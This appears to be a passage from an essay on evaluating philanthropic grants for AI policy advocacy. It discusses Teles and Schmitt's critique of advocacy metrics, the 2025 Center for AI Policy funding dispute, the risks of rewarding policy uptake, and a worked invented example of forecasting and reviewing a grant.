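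Teles and Schmitt's more radical advice was to evaluate advocates instead of their campaigns. A grantmaker would ask whether an organisation notices political changes early, understands its opponents, and changes tactics when the old ones stop working. Teles and Schmitt admired conservative American foundations whose staff read their grantees' work instead of demanding metrics. They also noted that some groups regularly lose their best young staff to more prominent ones, which helps the wider field even though it looks like a weakness. AI policy fellowships are designed to have this effect, and counting adopted ideas would miss most of it.

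Professional evaluators replied to the article in May 2011. David Devlin-Foltz, who ran the Aspen Institute's programme on evaluating advocacy, agreed that evaluators can rarely establish exactly who caused a change, but said they can still help advocates find out which of their assumptions were wrong. Julia Coffman and Tanya Beer of the Center for Evaluation Innovation objected that the article cited none of the methods evaluators had developed over the previous decade.

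Teles and Schmitt answered that some of those methods only disguise judgement. One guide let evaluators choose freely from 43 components to build a "logic model", a diagram of how a project should lead to its goal. Teles and Schmitt argued that this choice is still a matter of instinct and that evaluators should admit it. The remaining disagreement is narrower and concerns how much of the judgement a funder should write down in a fixed form.

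### Judgement and favouritism

An outsider can't easily tell whether a grantmaker is using trained judgement or favouring friends. Teles and Schmitt knew that the people an evaluator consults are biased. Groups that compete for money may judge each other too harshly, and leaders who are close to each other may be too generous. Their remedy was an evaluator with long experience and trusted contacts. But that trust takes years to build, and it may make it harder for a grantmaker to turn those contacts down.

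The problem is worse in a small field. By one insider's estimate, only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. According to 80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety*, success in the job depends heavily on judging people well. *What's wrong with grantmaking* (2026) includes a question about how strongly an applicant's former colleagues endorse them. In a field this size, the applicant, the colleagues and the grantmaker may all know one another.

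Open Philanthropy had a good reason for trusting its staff anyway, because programme officers who have to justify every grant to people who know less about the subject tend to recommend the grants that are easiest to justify, not the ones they think best. It kept some control through its "50/40/10 rule". Holden Karnofsky and Cari Tuna had to agree with the case for at least half of an officer's grantmaking. Up to another 40% could go to grants they could easily imagine agreeing with if they knew more. The last 10% could go to grants that met neither condition, after some basic checks.

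This rule limits what one officer can do alone, but it can't correct a preference that the officer shares with the organization's leaders. Open Philanthropy admitted in 2016 that it sometimes struggled to separate the case for a grant from the relationships around it. That September, it also stopped publishing detailed accounts of its grants by default, according to *Why we don't write in detail about every grant*. Outsiders therefore had less evidence to judge whether its officers were choosing well.

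### The Center for AI Policy

These concerns led to a public dispute in 2025, when the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, ran out of money and closed. It had promoted a licensing system for advanced AI, with independent auditors and emergency powers. In two years its staff met with congressional staffers more than 400 times, and three offices accepted its changes to their draft bills. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of seven posts, its director, Jason Green-Lowe, criticised the funders who had turned the group down.

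He estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and argued that advocates should outnumber researchers because good ideas don't spread without people to promote them. To explain the imbalance, he looked up the grantmaking staff of five funders. He found one person who clearly had several years' experience of political advocacy, five who might have, and ten with a little. He counted each of the five uncertain cases as half an expert and each of the ten with a little experience as 15% of one, which gave the equivalent of 5 advocates. A similar count gave 19 researchers.

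Green-Lowe also published the rejections. Open Philanthropy had written that the centre's counterfactual impact did not clear its "especially high bar" for lobbying organisations, and that it doubted the centre's political skills. It gave no scores and did not explain how high the bar was. Longview praised the centre's work but said it knew of more promising opportunities than its donors could fund. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, whose grantmakers are mostly part-time, told Green-Lowe that no functional fund in the world had formal criteria. Green-Lowe had spent five years running competitions for homelessness funding under formal criteria, which awarded, for example, up to eight points to applicants that provided as many apartments as they had promised.

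Green-Lowe had an obvious interest, because these funders had refused him money. His weights for partial experience are also arbitrary, though researchers would still outnumber advocates by more than two to one if all five uncertain cases counted as full experts. More importantly, the count shows who made the decisions, not whether the decisions were wrong. And housing homeless people is a service, and Teles and Schmitt accept standard methods of evaluation for services. An assessor can count apartments but has no similar way to measure a think tank's influence.

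The funders sent Green-Lowe some factual corrections, which he said did not affect his main point. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, said he was not qualified to judge the centre himself but warned that a group every major funder has declined is a risky choice for other donors. He wrote that funders often have private information and strong reasons not to publish criticism. Green-Lowe replied that he would probably have accepted specific criticisms, but that nobody had given him any. Another commenter said Green-Lowe's proposed reforms would be harder to carry out because few qualified people want to be full-time grantmakers.

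Tristan Williams, a former colleague whose account of the closure influenced *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, gave the funders' position some support. He wrote that people who knew the funding world blamed the centre's own mistakes more than any hostility to advocacy. It had hired too quickly, and two founding members had left early. When asked whether the centre's work had made a difference, he said, "we don't really know". But he thought funders set the bar too high, and estimated that only 1% to 15% of AI safety money goes to direct advocacy.

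Even counting the grants is difficult. *Stop donating to AI safety research* found only three policy grants among the 158 that Coefficient Giving made from one of its AI funds in 2025. A commenter then named several more, including grants to GovAI and the Center for a New American Security. The author conceded that searching for the word "policy" was not a robust method, but pointed out that none of the added groups was a 501(c)(4), the kind of organisation that may lobby freely.

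According to Green-Lowe, one major donor had tried to estimate how much good each group's laws would do and how close they had come to passing. Green-Lowe replied that this should have favoured his centre, whose laws were less likely to pass but would do much more good. He could be right, but that depends on numbers that neither side published.

### When uptake becomes the target

A funder who only counted adopted policies would have judged an ambitious group more harshly than that donor did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advocates can push for either a licensing law worth 100 units with a 2% chance of success or an advisory commission worth 1 unit with a 60% chance. The law has the higher expected value, at 2 units against 0.6. But the commission is 30 times as likely to be adopted, so groups that depend on a funder who counts adoptions will learn to propose commissions.

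The easy option may even make the better one harder to achieve. Teles and Schmitt warn that a small reform often lets politicians feel they have dealt with a problem, and that it can exhaust campaigners and mobilise opponents. Green-Lowe made a similar complaint about Biden's executive order. He thought advocates should have insisted on support from both parties, because an order backed by only one made later measures harder to pass. Counting adopted policies would have favoured the order, since a president can sign an order without waiting for Congress.

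Groups can also add to their count through other people's work, by endorsing a bill that is already likely to pass or publishing a proposal after officials have described their draft to them. The Center for AI Policy publicly endorsed about a dozen bills. Williams cited research suggesting that endorsements help bills attract co-sponsors, so these may have helped. But a funder who rewarded endorsements would soon get many more, mostly for popular bills.

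The tally also leaves out what happens after a law is signed, when companies and regulators still have to work out what it requires. A member of an OECD working group on AI complained that big companies employ people whose main job is to sit on standards bodies, while the few people who do this for AI safety fit it in around other work. Donors are unlikely to change this imbalance if they fund only efforts to pass new laws.

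One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that this kind of gaming was a reason to keep targets vague, because groups scored on meetings might schedule hundreds with unimportant staffers. Green-Lowe answered that a funder could also score the quality of the meetings. He noted that food inspectors publish their checklists, and restaurants have no easy way to pass without cleaning their kitchens. His argument works when a checklist covers most of what matters, but a checklist for AI policy would have to cover the effect on risk, which nobody can inspect.

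Ignoring uptake would be a mistake too. Green-Lowe listed eleven ideas from researchers that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed in enough detail for decision-makers to use. One was GovAI's 2020 proposal that AI companies promise in advance to share extraordinary profits. Five years later, he wrote, nobody had drafted a sample clause for a company to adopt. A grantmaker who looked only at publications and citations would not notice this. Official texts are also public and dated, so a grantee can't easily invent them. A grantmaker who ignores them has to rely even more on references and personal impressions.

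### Better ways to use the evidence

A funder can make uptake more informative by recording, before it pays, which provision it expects, by when, and what would count as close enough. It should also estimate the chance of adoption with and without the grant. Longview's website says its recommendations to donors include quantitative predictions, and Anima International's staff forecast a 35% chance for Poland's fur ban. The ban was adopted, but one outcome can't show whether 35% was reasonable. A funder with dozens of forecasts can check whether events it calls 35% likely happen about 35% of the time.

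The chance without the grant is harder to check. Green-Lowe couldn't tell whether Longview also makes predictions about the applicants it rejects. Such predictions would be especially useful because they could show how often similar proposals become law without the funder's money. The comparison would be rough, since a rejected group may have had weaker ideas or found another donor.

The funder should then log every result, including the bills that died and the papers nobody used. Teles recommended following the example of armies, which routinely write "after action reports" on their operations. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed counting the successes and failures among Open Philanthropy's grants, and offered $1,500 for the work. A log that staff keep from the start would be more reliable than a retrospective count, because nobody could quietly redefine a failed grant's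 purpose afterwards.

To find out why a policy changed, a grantmaker can have an interviewer question officials without telling them who the funder is. The interviewer should ask where a provision came from before naming any group, so that officials have less reason to flatter anyone. The National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy, which encourages foundations to fund advocacy, did something similar in seven reports covering 13 American states. Its staff checked groups' claims with policymakers, other groups and the media over a five-year period. Lisa Ranghelli, who directed the project, said that this could verify an advocate's role, but her organisation had an interest in finding that advocacy works. Grantmakers sometimes rely on less evidence than this. A recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund told the Center for AI Policy that he or she was "not a DC insider" and had mainly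 deferred to people in Washington.

An outside reviewer can change the estimate considerably. Capriati's figure of one year for The Humane League was far below the estimates for the wider movement, partly because she asked what a single charity had added. But Teles and Schmitt warn that advocates may admit their difficulties only to people they trust deeply, so an outside reviewer needs the grant officer's notes as well as interviews.

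A grantmaker should also review a policy again after a change of government. Reviewers of Biden's compute threshold would have recorded a success in late 2023 and a repeal in early 2025. A later review can also measure a policy's effects, as the repeat study of paint in Malawi did.

Finally, people who did not assess the grantee's influence should estimate the policy's effect on risk, preferably without knowing who promoted it. Otherwise a grant officer who has just shown that a grantee wrote a law will be tempted to believe that the law is good. In its climate work, Founders Pledge already considers separately whether advocacy changes a policy and whether the policy then works.

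### One grant, from forecast to review

In this invented example, a think tank asks for $1 million to campaign for a law that would make large AI developers report serious incidents to a national agency. The funder's staff estimate that the law has a 20% chance of passing within two years without the grant and 28% with it. They also estimate that the law, if passed, has a 60% chance of surviving the next election.

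A separate panel gives the law a 70% chance of reducing the risk, by an amount *B*, and a 30% chance of doing equal harm. Its expected value is therefore 0.7*B* − 0.3*B*, or 0.4*B*. The grant's expected value, before anyone knows whether the law will pass, is

0.08 × 0.6 × 0.4*B* ≈ 0.02*B*.

The forecast also shows how much credit the funder should expect if the law passes. In 100 such cases, the law would pass 28 times with the grant, and in 20 of those it would have passed anyway. The grant would have been necessary in the other 8, or 29% of the 28.

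The law passes after 18 months. The think tank wanted reports within 72 hours, but the law allows 15 days. The staff had written in advance that any deadline under 30 days would count as a success, so they log one without arguing about it.

An interviewer then asks six officials where the idea came from, and two name the think tank's draft unprompted. The funder judges this result twice as likely if the grant was necessary as if it was not, so by Bayes' rule the odds rise from 0.4 to 0.8, and the probability from 29% to 44%. But an outside reviewer finds a letter in which an industry association asked for nearly the same law a month before the think tank's draft. She judges such a letter 0.4 times as likely if the grant was necessary, so the odds fall to 0.32, and the probability to 24%.

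The government changes at the next election, but the law survives. The panel, which has not seen the interviews, looks at how companies have complied. Some companies now describe incidents so vaguely that the agency learns little from them, and managers consider an incident closed once a report is filed. The panel lowers its estimate of the chance that the law helps from 70% to 60%, which reduces the law's expected value to 0.2*B*.

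| | Forecast | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Law passes | 28% with the grant | Yes |
| Law survives the election | 60% if it passes | Yes |
| Grant was necessary | 29% if the law passes | 24% |
| Law's expected value | 0.4*B* | 0.2*B* |
| Grant's expected value, once the law has passed and survived | 0.11*B* | 0.05*B* |

A count of adopted policies would record the grant as a success. The grant's value at the review is also more than twice the 0.02*B* that the funder originally expected, but that figure allowed for the campaign's likely failure. It is fairer to compare the grant's value with the 0.11*B* that the forecast implied for a law that passed and survived, and the grant achieved less than half of that.

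The think tank now asks for another $1 million to campaign for a similar law on cybersecurity. The reviewer finds that the same industry association is already lobbying for that law, so the funder declines. It instead offers a smaller grant to help the agency write clearer reporting rules. The funder's staff record a new forecast that the agency has a 15% chance of adopting such rules within two years without the grant, and a 25% chance with it.
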